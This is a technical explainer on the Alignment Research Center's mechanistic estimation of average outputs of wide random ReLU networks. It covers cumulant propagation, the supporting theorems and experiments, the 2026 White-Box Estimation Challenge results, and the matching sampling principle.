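Most theory about wide random networks averages over the weights for a fixed input, not over inputs for fixed weights. Here the average over the weights is always 0, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive. But an individual network's average output over inputs is not 0. With one hidden layer its typical size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so an estimator that always returned 0 would do badly.

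### Why correlations matter

Networks with one hidden layer are easy to estimate because each neuron's weighted sum is exactly Gaussian. If the sum has standard deviation σ, its average after the ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Neurons in the second layer are harder because their inputs are neither Gaussian nor independent of each other.

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the cost of ignoring dependence with the circuit

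(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

Each inner gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/16, but the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. The error comes from x₂, which feeds both inner gates. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance of the two gates is the variance of x₂ times the averages of x₁ and x₃:

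1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16.

Adding this to the first estimate gives the correct answer, 1/8.

The same thing happens in a small ReLU network. Let z₁ and z₂ be standard Gaussians with correlation 0.6, and let a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂). A neuron in the next layer computes u = a₁ − a₂ and outputs ReLU(u). Both a₁ and a₂ have mean 0.399, so u has mean 0. If we treat u as Gaussian, its standard deviation determines the estimate.

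| Method | Standard deviation of u | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the covariance of a₁ and a₂ | 0.826 | 0.329 |
| Including the covariance | 0.568 | 0.227 |
| Exact calculation | 0.568 | 0.178 |

Including the covariance removes about two thirds of the error. The rest arises because u is far from Gaussian, since it is 0 whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens 35 percent of the time. In a wide layer, u would be a sum of hundreds of terms and much closer to Gaussian.

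### Cumulants

Cumulants extend means and covariances to larger groups of variables. The first-order cumulant of a variable is its mean, and the second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the average of

(X − E[X])(Y − E[Y])(Z − E[Z]).

A third-order cumulant can detect dependence that covariances miss. Suppose X and Y are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Z = XY. The means and covariances of X, Y and Z are all 0, but their third-order joint cumulant is 1.

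In general, cumulants are defined so that the average of a product can be computed by listing every way to divide its factors into groups, multiplying the cumulants of the groups in each division, and adding the results. For two factors this gives E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y), the rule used for the circuit. All cumulants of order three and higher are 0 for a Gaussian distribution, so these cumulants measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian.

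Cumulant propagation tracks the cumulants up to some maximum order K. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* traces the general method to the center's own work from 2022, and other researchers had already used versions limited to means and covariances. With K = 2, the algorithm starts with means of 0, variances of 1 and covariances of 0 for the inputs. It then repeats two steps for each layer:

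1. **Apply the weights.** If the previous layer has mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the weighted sums have mean Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, where W is the weight matrix. This step is exact if μ and Σ are.
2. **Apply the ReLU.** The algorithm treats each weighted sum as Gaussian. If it has mean m and standard deviation s, the mean after the ReLU is mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s), where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. A similar formula gives the variance. To update the covariance of two different neurons, the algorithm multiplies it by the probability that the first is active and the probability that the second is active.

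After the last layer, the algorithm returns the estimated means. Like ARC's estimators for random products, it alternates between deduction and projection.

The covariance rule in the second step comes from a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of the Hermite polynomials that also appear in the halfspace estimator. For a standard Gaussian z, the expansion of ReLU begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1).

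These three terms account for about 98 percent of the mean square of ReLU(z). Because the polynomials are uncorrelated, the covariance of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) is also a simple series in the correlation ρ:

ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + smaller terms.

The algorithm keeps only the first term. This approximation is accurate when correlations are small, as they are in wide random networks. With a correlation of 0.6, the first term is 0.150 and the true covariance is 0.180. With a correlation of 0.06, they are 0.0150 and 0.0153.

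For larger K, the weight step multiplies the table of third-order cumulants by three copies of W, and so on for higher orders. The activation step uses a longer formula that sums over the ways cumulants of the weighted sums can combine.

### Why width helps

Two neurons in the same layer are each a weighted sum of the same n values from the layer before. If we assume for simplicity that these values are independent, the covariance of the two neurons is a sum of n terms, each containing one weight from each neuron. The terms are typically of order 1/n and have random signs, so they mostly cancel, and the total is of order √n × 1/n = 1/√n.

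A third-order cumulant of three different neurons is a sum of n terms, each containing three weights. Each term is of order n^(−3/2), and the sum is of order 1/n. In general, cumulants of r different neurons are of order n^(−(r−1)/2). At width 256, ignoring constants, this is 1/16 for covariances, 1/256 for third-order cumulants and 1/4,096 for fourth-order ones. Wu and colleagues proved bounds of this size for polynomial activation functions, without assuming that the values in the previous layer are independent.

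When an algorithm stops at order K, the first cumulants it drops are those of order K + 1, which have size n^(−K/2) when all the neurons are different. The squared error should therefore be of order 1/n^K, so each additional order divides it by n, as long as cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once don't add a larger error.

### Repeated neurons

Those cumulants are a problem because the cancellation depends on random signs. A neuron's variance contains the squares of its weights, which are all positive and so don't cancel, and the variance therefore doesn't shrink as the network gets wider.

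This breaks the covariance series. The variance of ReLU(z) is the covariance of ReLU(z) with itself, so ρ = 1 and the series becomes

0.250 + 0.080 + 0.007 + … = 0.341.

Keeping only the first term makes the variance 27 percent too low at any width. The two-step procedure above avoids this error because its separate formula for variances computes the variance directly, as the average of ReLU(z)² minus the square of the average of ReLU(z), which is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

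Wu and colleagues extend this idea to higher orders with what they call power cumulants. They treat the square of a neuron's value, and its higher powers, as additional variables. For example, the third-order cumulant that contains X twice and Y once can be written as

κ(X, X, Y) = Cov(X², Y) − 2E[X] · Cov(X, Y).

Both covariances on the right are between different neurons, so their series shrink quickly in a wide network. All the parts that do not shrink with width are in single-neuron averages, which the algorithm can calculate directly.

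Odd values of K need a second correction. The fourth-order cumulant in which two neurons appear twice each is a sum of n terms of order 1/n². Each term contains only squared weights, so the terms don't cancel and the total is of order 1/n. An algorithm with K = 3 that ignored all fourth-order cumulants could therefore have a squared error of order 1/n² instead of 1/n³.

To prevent this, the algorithm also tracks the sum of all the fourth-order cumulants with paired neurons. This single number is enough because every neuron in the next layer combines all n values with random weights, which largely averages out the differences between them. For K = 1, the corresponding number is the sum of the variances.

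### The two theorems

Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions. The tolerance ε may shrink as the width n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Both theorems guarantee a mean squared error of order ε², averaged over the random weights:

- In general, the algorithm takes time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling.
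- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a version of the algorithm takes time of order n/ε².

The algorithm uses the smallest K for which 1/n^K is at most ε². The table shows how the computation grows with n at fixed depth.

| K | Squared error | Basic version | Factorized version | Sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | same as basic | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | same as basic | n⁴ |
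| 3 | 1/n³ | n⁴ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The basic version is slow because it multiplies n^K cumulants of order K by the weight matrix W, which takes n^(K+1) steps. For K = 3, each layer creates new third-order cumulants mainly by combining covariances, so the factorized version can store them as a sum of products of three vectors, with the number of products proportional to n. It multiplies only these vectors by W, which takes n³ steps instead of n⁴ and gives the same estimate. However, the number of products grows at every layer, so the total computation grows with the square of the depth.

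In the last two rows, the factorized version is faster than sampling by a factor of n². The theorem guarantees only a factor of n because K must be a whole number. If ε² is slightly below 1/n³, the algorithm needs K = 4 and takes n⁴ steps, while sampling takes slightly more than n⁵. If ε² is slightly below 1/n, the algorithm needs K = 2 and takes n³ steps, about the same as sampling. The second theorem therefore requires a smaller tolerance.

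The theorems do not cover a network of fixed width as ε goes to 0. At fixed width, a larger K does not guarantee a better estimate, because the constant in front of 1/n^K can grow with K. Whether a mechanistic estimator can match sampling in this case is an open problem.

The theorems also don't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial. The proof bounds every term of the expansions in the activation step, and these expansions are finite for polynomials but infinite for ReLU. Wu and colleagues do not expect the ReLU expansions to converge at a fixed width, but they do expect that cutting them off after a fixed number of terms leaves an error that shrinks at the right rate as n grows. This is hard to prove partly because some of the ReLU coefficients become arbitrarily large as a neuron's variance approaches 0. A proof would have to show that neurons with such small variance are rare enough in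 a random network. So far, the evidence that the method works for ReLU is experimental.

### Tests on ReLU networks

Wu and colleagues tested networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, with K from 1 to 4 and five random draws of the weights for each configuration. To find the true averages, they ran about 17 billion (2³⁴) random inputs through the networks. They measured computation in floating-point operations, such as single additions and multiplications.

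At width 256, the gain over sampling depended strongly on depth:

- With two hidden layers, the factorized algorithms did better than sampling by a factor of about 1,000.
- With four, the factor was about 10 to 100, and in some cases higher. The best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude.
- With eight, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4.

Sampling's squared error is inversely proportional to its computation, so these factors give both the reduction in squared error for the same computation and the reduction in computation for the same error. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling gained a factor of at most about 10.

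With four hidden layers, the squared error closely followed the predicted 1/n^K rate at large widths. In narrow networks the algorithms did poorly, and raising K could make the estimates worse. Two smooth activation functions, GELU and tanh, gave results similar to those for ReLU.

When Wu and colleagues also removed the two corrections for repeated neurons, the squared error no longer shrank with increasing width, and the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. According to ARC, its researchers found these corrections only after they made beating sampling their explicit goal.

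The gains shrink, and often disappear, when measured in running time instead of operations. On Nvidia B200 processors, the algorithms were still faster than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, but ARC reports that they are often slower overall. Most of the running time goes to a small fraction of the operations, which the code carries out inefficiently in Python. The code also computes many cumulants more than once, since κ(X, Y, Z) and κ(Z, Y, X) are the same number, and the operation counts leave out this duplicated work. Wu and colleagues expect that more programming effort would close much of the gap, especially for wide networks.

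### Rare events

Cumulant propagation has a larger advantage over sampling when estimating the probability of a rare event. To test this, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in networks of width 256 with a step function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They used the factorized algorithm with K = 3, which took about as much computation as 5,695 forward passes.

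Cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30 percent for probabilities around two in a million, 100 times lower than 1/5,695. Plain sampling would need about six million passes for that accuracy, or roughly 1,100 times as much computation. The algorithm outperformed every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/5,695. Below that, no method did much better than answering 0. These errors are averages over groups of networks with similar probabilities, so the error for an individual network could be larger.

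Third-order cumulants explain much of the advantage. A small departure from a Gaussian can change probabilities in the tail proportionally far more than those near the center. For example, if a variable has mean 0, variance 1, a third-order cumulant of 0.1 and negligible higher-order cumulants, its chance of exceeding 0 differs from a Gaussian's by about 1 percent, but its chance of exceeding 3 is 44 percent higher, at 0.00194 instead of 0.00135.

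Two of the other methods tested support this explanation. Both ran random inputs through the network to estimate the distribution just before the threshold, then extrapolated to the tail. One estimated only the mean and variance and assumed the distribution was Gaussian. The other also estimated the third-order cumulant and did better. Cumulant propagation did better still, because it calculated the third-order cumulants from the weights more accurately than sampling could estimate them with the same computation.

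### Training on the estimate

The estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so one can also use it to train a network. The training procedure calculates the average loss with cumulant propagation, instead of measuring the loss on random inputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small distillation task, in which a student network learns to imitate a random teacher network. Both networks had four hidden layers, each 16 neurons wide in the teacher and 8 in the student.

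The loss was the average squared difference between the teacher's output A and the student's output B. It depends only on means, variances and covariances:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

To calculate these, Wu and colleagues treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice, and ran cumulant propagation on it with K = 2. For comparison, they trained the student in the ordinary way on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as much computation per step. Both methods ran for 256 steps. The student learned from the calculated loss, but slightly less efficiently than from random inputs.

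Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the algorithm's accuracy guarantee applies to random weights, and training moves the student's weights away from random. ARC expects that an estimator for trained networks would need advice about which higher-order cumulants to track. Second, cumulant propagation has no noise, but it can be wrong in the same direction at every step, and those errors accumulate. Random batches give a noisy loss that is correct on average, so the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

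## What happens when random networks become deeper?

In Wu and colleagues' tests, the advantage of cumulant propagation over sampling shrank as networks got deeper. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd ran a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, to find better algorithms. Variants of sampling did best in one of the two main rounds, which used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. In the other, which used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, cumulant methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200.

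### The contest

An entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average output of every neuron over Gaussian inputs. The weights have the same distribution as in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The grader measures the mean squared error in the last layer and multiplies it by the fraction of the computing budget that the program used, with a minimum multiplier of 0.1. The lowest score wins. The budget mainly counts arithmetic operations, so fast hardware gives no advantage.

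AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the first budget at 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, and Phase 2 allowed 2.2 × 10¹². In each phase, the budget is enough for about 65,000 forward passes. Stopping early cannot improve the score of plain sampling, because halving the number of passes doubles the error and halves the multiplier.

Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but the Alignment Research Center wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid black-box sampling entirely. It also admitted that its own methods break down as depth grows. The center offered a separate prize for algorithmic ideas. According to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling.

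In a warm-up round with eight hidden layers, the best entries appeared to combine third-order cumulant propagation with learned corrections. Phase 1 then raised the depth to 32.

### Phase 1: sampling with better directions

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best Phase 1 methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

One reason is that depth makes sampling easier. A neuron's output has a variance of about 0.68 after one hidden layer but 0.042 after 32, because each random layer makes the outputs for different inputs more alike. With the full budget, plain sampling has a mean squared error of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷.

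*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations of Deep Random ReLU* (team skibidi toilet, 2026) describes the best-scoring published design. It uses the fact that these networks have no bias terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. A Gaussian input is a random length times an independent random direction, and in 256 dimensions the average length is about 15.984. The network's average output is therefore exactly this average length times its average output over inputs of length 1, so the random length adds no error.

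The remaining task is to average over directions, and evenly spread directions do this better than random ones. In the plane, for example, the average of x⁴ over all directions is 3/8. The four directions along the axes give 1/2. Adding the four diagonal directions gives

(1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4)/8 = 3/8,

which is exact.

The 256-dimensional version uses 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites, for a total of 66,048 directions. Any two directions from different sets have a dot product of 1/16 or −1/16. Averaging over all of them gives the exact answer for every polynomial of degree 5 or less, so the error for a network comes only from the part of its output that such polynomials cannot capture.

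| Inputs | Squared error × number of inputs |
|---|---|
| Random Gaussian inputs | 0.042 |
| Random directions in opposite pairs | 0.029 |
| The 66,048 chosen directions | 0.018 |

The program also reads the weights. It calculates the first layer's means and the second layer's variances exactly, and it skips most of the work for neurons that are rarely active. On 100 new networks, skibidi toilet measured a mean squared error of 2.60 × 10⁻⁷ using 41 percent of the budget, which gives a score about six times better than plain sampling's. Another participant, skye_nygaard (2026), independently built the same set of directions and reports an error of 2.42 × 10⁻⁷ and a score 4.2 times better than the grader's Monte Carlo reference.

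Despite reading the weights, the design is not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it assumes that the directions it tries represent the rest.

### How much better could a sampler do?

Extending the exactness to degree 6 would take at least 2.86 million directions, 43 times as many. Adjusting the existing directions would not help much. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the contest's published methods, describes a theorem by the participant kaileh57 about fixed rules, which choose their directions without using the network's weights. In the infinite-width model of these networks, no fixed rule with at most 66,048 directions and no negative weights on those directions can improve on this design's discrepancy, a measure of error, by more than 0.024 percent.

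Participants disagree about why the design works. One, ely2sh, credits the constant dot products between sets, not exactness up to degree 5. Leaving out one of the 129 sets destroys the exactness, but ely2sh found that this raised the error by only about 1 percent. Team Puffi measured a difference of about 19 percent, and nobody has explained the discrepancy.

A rule that adapts to the network might do much better. The participant andrei_bulzan used the true averages to choose unequal weights for the 129 sets, separately for each network. This reduced the error about fivefold, even for outputs left out of the fit. But a contestant doesn't know the true averages, and the best substitute andrei_bulzan could calculate from the network removed only about 1 percent of the error.

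The entry at the top of the public leaderboard on 18 August, by ednacob, may use a better method. Its error was 3.63 × 10⁻⁸, about a fifth of what this class of design achieves, but ednacob had not published the method. AIcrowd's final rescoring had just removed two entries with even lower errors, which no published technique could explain.

The published methods are a small and selective sample. According to the forum post *A technique census of Phase 1*, one participant checked 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The prizes for scores gave leading teams a reason to keep their methods secret.

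### Why cumulant methods did badly at depth 32

In skibidi toilet's run on Phase 1 networks, ARC's third-order cumulant propagation had a mean squared error of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, 11 times that of full-budget sampling, and used three times the budget. The second-order version used less than 1 percent of the budget but had an error of 6.8 × 10⁻⁵.

The participant hyojun_kwon traced the problem to errors that pass from layer to layer without shrinking. The weights have variance 2/n so that signals stay about the same size, and this also keeps errors the same size. If an estimator makes every mean and standard deviation in one layer 1 percent too large, the final answer will also be 1 percent too large, even if the formulas for the remaining layers are perfect. If all 32 layers added equal errors in the same direction, the total error would be 32 times one layer's error, and the squared error would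 be 1,024 times as large.

Experiments by other participants support this account:

- When skibidi toilet deliberately introduced an error of 0.195 percent into the second layer's variances, the design's final squared error rose by a factor of 4.2.
- The participant keenanpepper supplied a learned estimator with the true means and covariances at every layer. Its error fell to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a hundredth of the error of ordinary covariance propagation.
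- The participant pscamillo multiplied all the second-order estimates by a single constant, 0.9921, and reduced their squared error by a factor of about three. Nobody has derived that constant from the theory.

Third-order cumulants help less as networks get deeper. The original census reports measurements by hyojun_kwon in which the third-order method's gain fell from 46-fold at depth 4 to 1.3-fold at depth 32, where it was also unstable. The census does not name the baseline for these gains. Fourth-order propagation ran out of memory at depth 32 on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

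*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* improves the cumulant approach by approximating the fourth-order cumulants from the covariances at each layer. In the team's tests, this reduced the third-order method's error by 77 percent, but the entry still scored about 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, 2.5 times worse than plain sampling.

### Phase 2: wider and shallower networks

For Phase 2, the organizers chose width 1,024 and depth 16 to make cumulant methods more competitive. Early entries also used other methods. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch*, a write-up from 26 August 2026, describes an estimate that weights its own version of covariance propagation at 0.75 and random sampling at 0.25. The blend scored 3.04 × 10⁻⁷, 25 percent better than its baseline.

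Third-order methods soon did far better. The most detailed public account is by 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, a one-person team that ranked tenth of 139 on 10 September. Wu and colleagues' factorized third-order algorithm would have taken 3.7 times the budget on these networks. 504aldo improved it in three stages:

1. **Rearranging the calculation.** Combining matrix products reduced the computation to half the budget. The mean squared error was 4.5 × 10⁻⁸.
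2. **Approximating fourth-order cumulants.** Much of the fourth-order information the algorithm needs is close to a multiple of the covariance matrix, with one multiplier per layer. Including it reduced the error to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ at almost no cost.
3. **Compressing older terms.** Each layer creates third-order cumulants that the algorithm must carry through all later layers. The older ones need fewer numbers to describe them. Compressing them and using Strassen's matrix multiplication reduced the computation to a quarter of the budget.

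The final version had an error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ and a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. 504aldo estimates that the best sampling methods from Phase 1 would score about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on these networks, more than 200 times worse.

The method is partly empirical. 504aldo fitted the second-stage multipliers to eight public networks and has no proven explanation of why they work. Another participant tested a similar relationship and found that it held almost perfectly in the first layer but hardly at all in the last. 504aldo replied that the two tests had measured different fourth-order quantities.

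The leader on 10 September had about half 504aldo's score, with slightly lower error and less computation. None of the top teams had published a Phase 2 method by then, so it is unknown whether they also used cumulants.

Submissions closed on 17 October. A participant wrote on AIcrowd's forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but searches in early December found no final results. The September standings are provisional because the final ranking uses new networks.

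### How deep is too deep?

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error of order-K cumulant propagation grows with depth as (L/n)^K, where L is the number of layers and n is the width. The ratio L/n was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. Cumulant methods did well in Wu and colleagues' own tests, which used four layers and width 256, so L/n was also 1/64.

| Method | Width 256, depth 32 | Width 1,024, depth 16 |
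|---|---|---|
| Sampling, full budget | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Covariance propagation (K = 2) | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Third-order propagation (K = 3) | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The entries are mean squared errors that skibidi toilet, 504aldo and the grader measured. The conjecture predicts that the error falls between the two shapes by a factor of 64 for K = 2 and 512 for K = 3. The measured factors are about 21 and 160. The trend matches the prediction, but two shapes and different implementations are not a precise test.

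The conjecture also suggests how deep a network can be before sampling becomes more accurate than cumulant propagation for the same compute. The factorized third-order algorithm takes about 30n³L² operations, the same as about 15nL forward passes. With that many passes, sampling has a squared error of order 1/(nL). Ignoring constants, the conjectured squared error of (L/n)³ is smaller than this when L⁴ < n², so cumulant propagation is more accurate when the depth is below about √n. The same comparison for K = 2 gives √n. Phase 1 used 32 layers at width 256, which is deeper than the √n of 16, while Phase 2 used 16 layers at width 1,024, which is shallower than the √n of 32.

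Measurements by jamesrahenry are consistent with this. With equal computation, plain sampling became more accurate than a simple analytic method at a depth below 24 for width 64, around 32 for width 256, and at 48 or more for width 1,024. The two methods were about equally accurate at the Phase 1 shape, but that comparison gave sampling only 512 passes. The full Phase 1 budget allows over 100 times as many, while the analytic method does not benefit from the extra computation.

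### Open cases

At least three kinds of random network remain beyond the existing theorems.

If depth L grows in proportion to width n, L/n stays constant, so widening the network no longer reduces the conjectured error. An estimator for this case would need to stop errors from accumulating or use a better summary of each layer than its low-order cumulants.

At a fixed width, sampling reaches any tolerance with enough passes, but adding cumulants may not. The original census describes a test in which the participant amalgonim calculated final averages from exact moments of Phase 1 networks. The error fell to 1.47 × 10⁻⁸ at order 4, then rose as amalgonim included higher orders. Plain sampling gets below that error after about three million passes.

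A recurrent network applies the same weight matrix at every step. The argument that high-order cumulants are small relies on each layer having independent weights, whose random signs make most terms cancel. When the weights repeat, the terms can become correlated across steps.

None of these cases yet establishes a complexity-theoretic barrier, which would have to rule out every efficient algorithm that reads the weights. The contest tested only particular algorithms. The #P-hardness proofs use networks with carefully chosen weights, and no known reduction extends their hardness to random networks.

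ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor, a stronger goal than matching sampling. Sampling's squared error after t runs is proportional to 1/t, so the sum of these errors over t grows without limit. For the conjectured estimator, the corresponding sum would be finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports mechanistic estimators that achieve this for several problems, including random k-CNF formulas, but also reports a counterexample to the general conjecture. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, and ARC checked it in the proof assistant Lean.

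The counterexample is a deep random computation but not an MLP, because it passes a state through a long series of random lookup tables. The result is about the number of table lookups rather than total computation, and Hilton and colleagues note that extending it to ordinary algorithms may require a hardness assumption. It does not settle whether a mechanistic estimator can always match sampling, and they regard it as only slight evidence that one cannot.

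## Can an explanation of the network make up for worst-case hardness?

Someone who builds a hard network often knows a fact that would make it easy to estimate. For example, one of the constants in the polynomial network that limits black-box estimators reveals the average, so a short note pointing to that constant would let an estimator read off the average. According to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation, like this note, that lets a mechanistic estimator match sampling. The explanation is a string of bits for an algorithm to use, and people may find it as hard to read as the weights.

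### The matching sampling principle

An architecture M fixes the shape of a network, and the weights θ, a string of |θ| bits, complete it. In a first version of the principle, every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times |θ|. Given θ and π, the estimator must meet three conditions for every tolerance ε:

- Its running time is at most a constant times that of 1/ε² forward passes.
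- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves on average with 1/ε² passes.
- It is mechanistic.

A single estimator must handle all weight settings, including those chosen by an adversary. Each setting can have its own explanation, but that explanation must work for every ε.

ARC limits the length of π partly because it hopes to learn π alongside θ during training, using a similar amount of compute. It also thinks that the structure in an object can hardly take much more space to describe than the object itself.

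To show why an explanation might be enough, ARC describes a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, although a rough calculation predicts 50 percent. Sampling detects the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates share inputs, an explanation that identifies the shared inputs lets the estimator correct its calculation. Or perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and about 502 of their 1,024 settings happen to give 1. There is no deeper reason for that number, so the explanation only needs to identify the ten bits. The estimator can then run all 1,024 settings and get the exact average, while 1,024 random samples would leave a typical error of 0.016.

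With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would assume that half of the remaining settings give 1. Its typical error would be 0.011, compared with 0.022 for sampling. Because of cases like this, ARC aims only to match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

The first version has a loophole, because the explanation can be the average itself, which the estimator then copies. ARC closes this by giving the network a second input, the context c. The estimator receives θ, π and a random c, and has to estimate the average of M(c, x) over x for that c. The second condition now limits the squared error averaged over c.

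Since the explanation π cannot depend on the context c, it would have to list the average for every possible context. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so the list would be far too long. Facts about how the network works, however, can help with many contexts at once. The fix does little when there are few contexts, because a table of 1,024 averages easily fits into an explanation as long as millions of weights.

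ARC doesn't require the estimator to be accurate for every context c, because c could be a program that the network runs on x. Accuracy for every c would then require the estimator to handle the worst possible program without any explanation of it.

In complexity terms, π is advice for computing the average from c once the network is fixed. It is advice rather than a certificate because it is the same for every context and the estimator uses it without checking it. It can therefore make up for hardness that comes from the weights, but not for hardness that comes from the context. In Wu and colleagues' theorems about random MLPs, all the weights count as context and θ is empty, so the estimator has to succeed without an explanation.

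ARC has made partial progress on a case that does need an explanation. The network has a single, very wide hidden layer with random incoming weights, followed by a layer whose weights can be anything and a final nonlinearity. Cumulant propagation is unreliable here because an adversary can choose weights that make high-order cumulants the largest. Before the final nonlinearity, the network is close to a polynomial in its inputs, so ARC supplies the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. The necessary coefficients fit as long as 1/ε² is smaller than the width of the hidden layer. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. When ARC described the problem in 2025, it had only partly worked out how to do this fast enough.

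### Adleman's argument

In 1978, Adleman showed that advice can replace an algorithm's random choices. By the same argument, one fixed list of test inputs can work for all circuits of a given size.

If s bits are enough to describe each circuit, there are at most 2ˢ circuits. For any one of them, the average over a list of N random inputs is off by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). The probability that the list fails for at least one circuit is at most 2ˢ times this. Once N exceeds about 0.35(s + 1)/ε², this bound is below 1, so at least one list gives an average within ε for every circuit.

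For descriptions of ten million bits and an error of 0.01, this list has about 35 billion inputs. Sampling needs only about 10,000 because it can draw new inputs for each circuit. A fixed list must be about s times longer to give accurate estimates for all 2ˢ circuits.

### The principle without the word "mechanistic"

An explanation can remove this extra factor. The following derivation is not from a published source. It combines Adleman's idea with Markov's inequality, which implies that a nonnegative random quantity exceeds twice its mean less than half the time.

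We fix the tolerance for now and build |θ| + 1 lists of random inputs into the estimator. Each list has 2/ε² inputs, twice as many as sampling would use.

1. For a given θ, the squared error from one list, averaged over contexts, has a mean equal to half of what the principle allows.
2. By Markov's inequality, a list has more than twice this mean error, and so breaks the limit, with probability below 1/2.
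3. All |θ| + 1 lists break the limit with probability below 2^(−|θ|−1).
4. There are 2^|θ| weight settings. The probability that any of them is left without a good list is therefore below 1/2, so some choice of lists works for all of them.

The explanation is the index of a good list, which takes about log₂|θ| bits, or 24 bits for a network with ten million bits of weights. The estimator runs the network on the inputs in that list and averages the outputs.

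The same explanation must work for every tolerance, so it must name a good list of each size. If we round the sizes up to powers of two, a network with n input bits needs at most n lists, because 2ⁿ runs cover every input. For 300 input bits, naming the lists at 24 bits each takes about 300 × 24 = 7,200 bits, far fewer than the ten million allowed.

Instead of built-in lists, the estimator can use Goldreich's method, described earlier, which generates all its test inputs from two 300-bit strings. Its squared error, averaged over all choices of the two strings, equals that of sampling with the same number of runs, so at least one choice does no worse. Storing one such pair for each size takes 180,000 bits, or about 2n² bits in general, which fits within the limit for a fully connected network of width n.

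Without the word "mechanistic", the principle has a short proof for such networks. The estimator in the proof samples the network at well-chosen inputs and does not explain why the network behaves as it does. Replacing "mechanistic" with "deterministic" would not exclude this estimator, because it makes no random choices. All the content of the conjecture is therefore in the "mechanistic" condition, which ARC has not defined.

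### What "mechanistic" means

A mechanistic estimator is supposed to reason deductively. Hilton takes this to mean that the estimator may generalize from one input to others only if it identifies why they should behave alike.

The estimator may not treat the inputs it has checked as representative, and the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* extends this rule to the network's parts. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume they are correlated in general, even if the samples come from a distribution it calculated mechanistically for an earlier layer.

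The example in that essay is the Liouville function λ(i), which is 1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate its average over all numbers up to 2³⁰. Its values for 1 to 8 are 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 and −1, which add up to −2. An estimator that treated these eight numbers as representative would return −2/8 = −0.25.

A mechanistic estimator might instead assume that λ is 1 for about half of the numbers and that its values at different numbers are uncorrelated. The eight values then give no information about the others, so the estimator returns −2/2³⁰, or about −0.000000002. If the values of λ behave like coin flips, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from 0, so this estimate is about as accurate as one based on a billion random samples. The estimator may also choose at random which numbers to check,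 because the rule forbids only extrapolating from their values.

The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first was proved long ago. ARC described the second as unproven but implied by the Riemann hypothesis, which was open at the time and was proved with AI in November 2026. The hypothesis implies that the sum of the first N values grows hardly faster than √N, as a sum of coin flips would. It does not imply that the values are fully independent, but the estimate needs only the bound on the sum.

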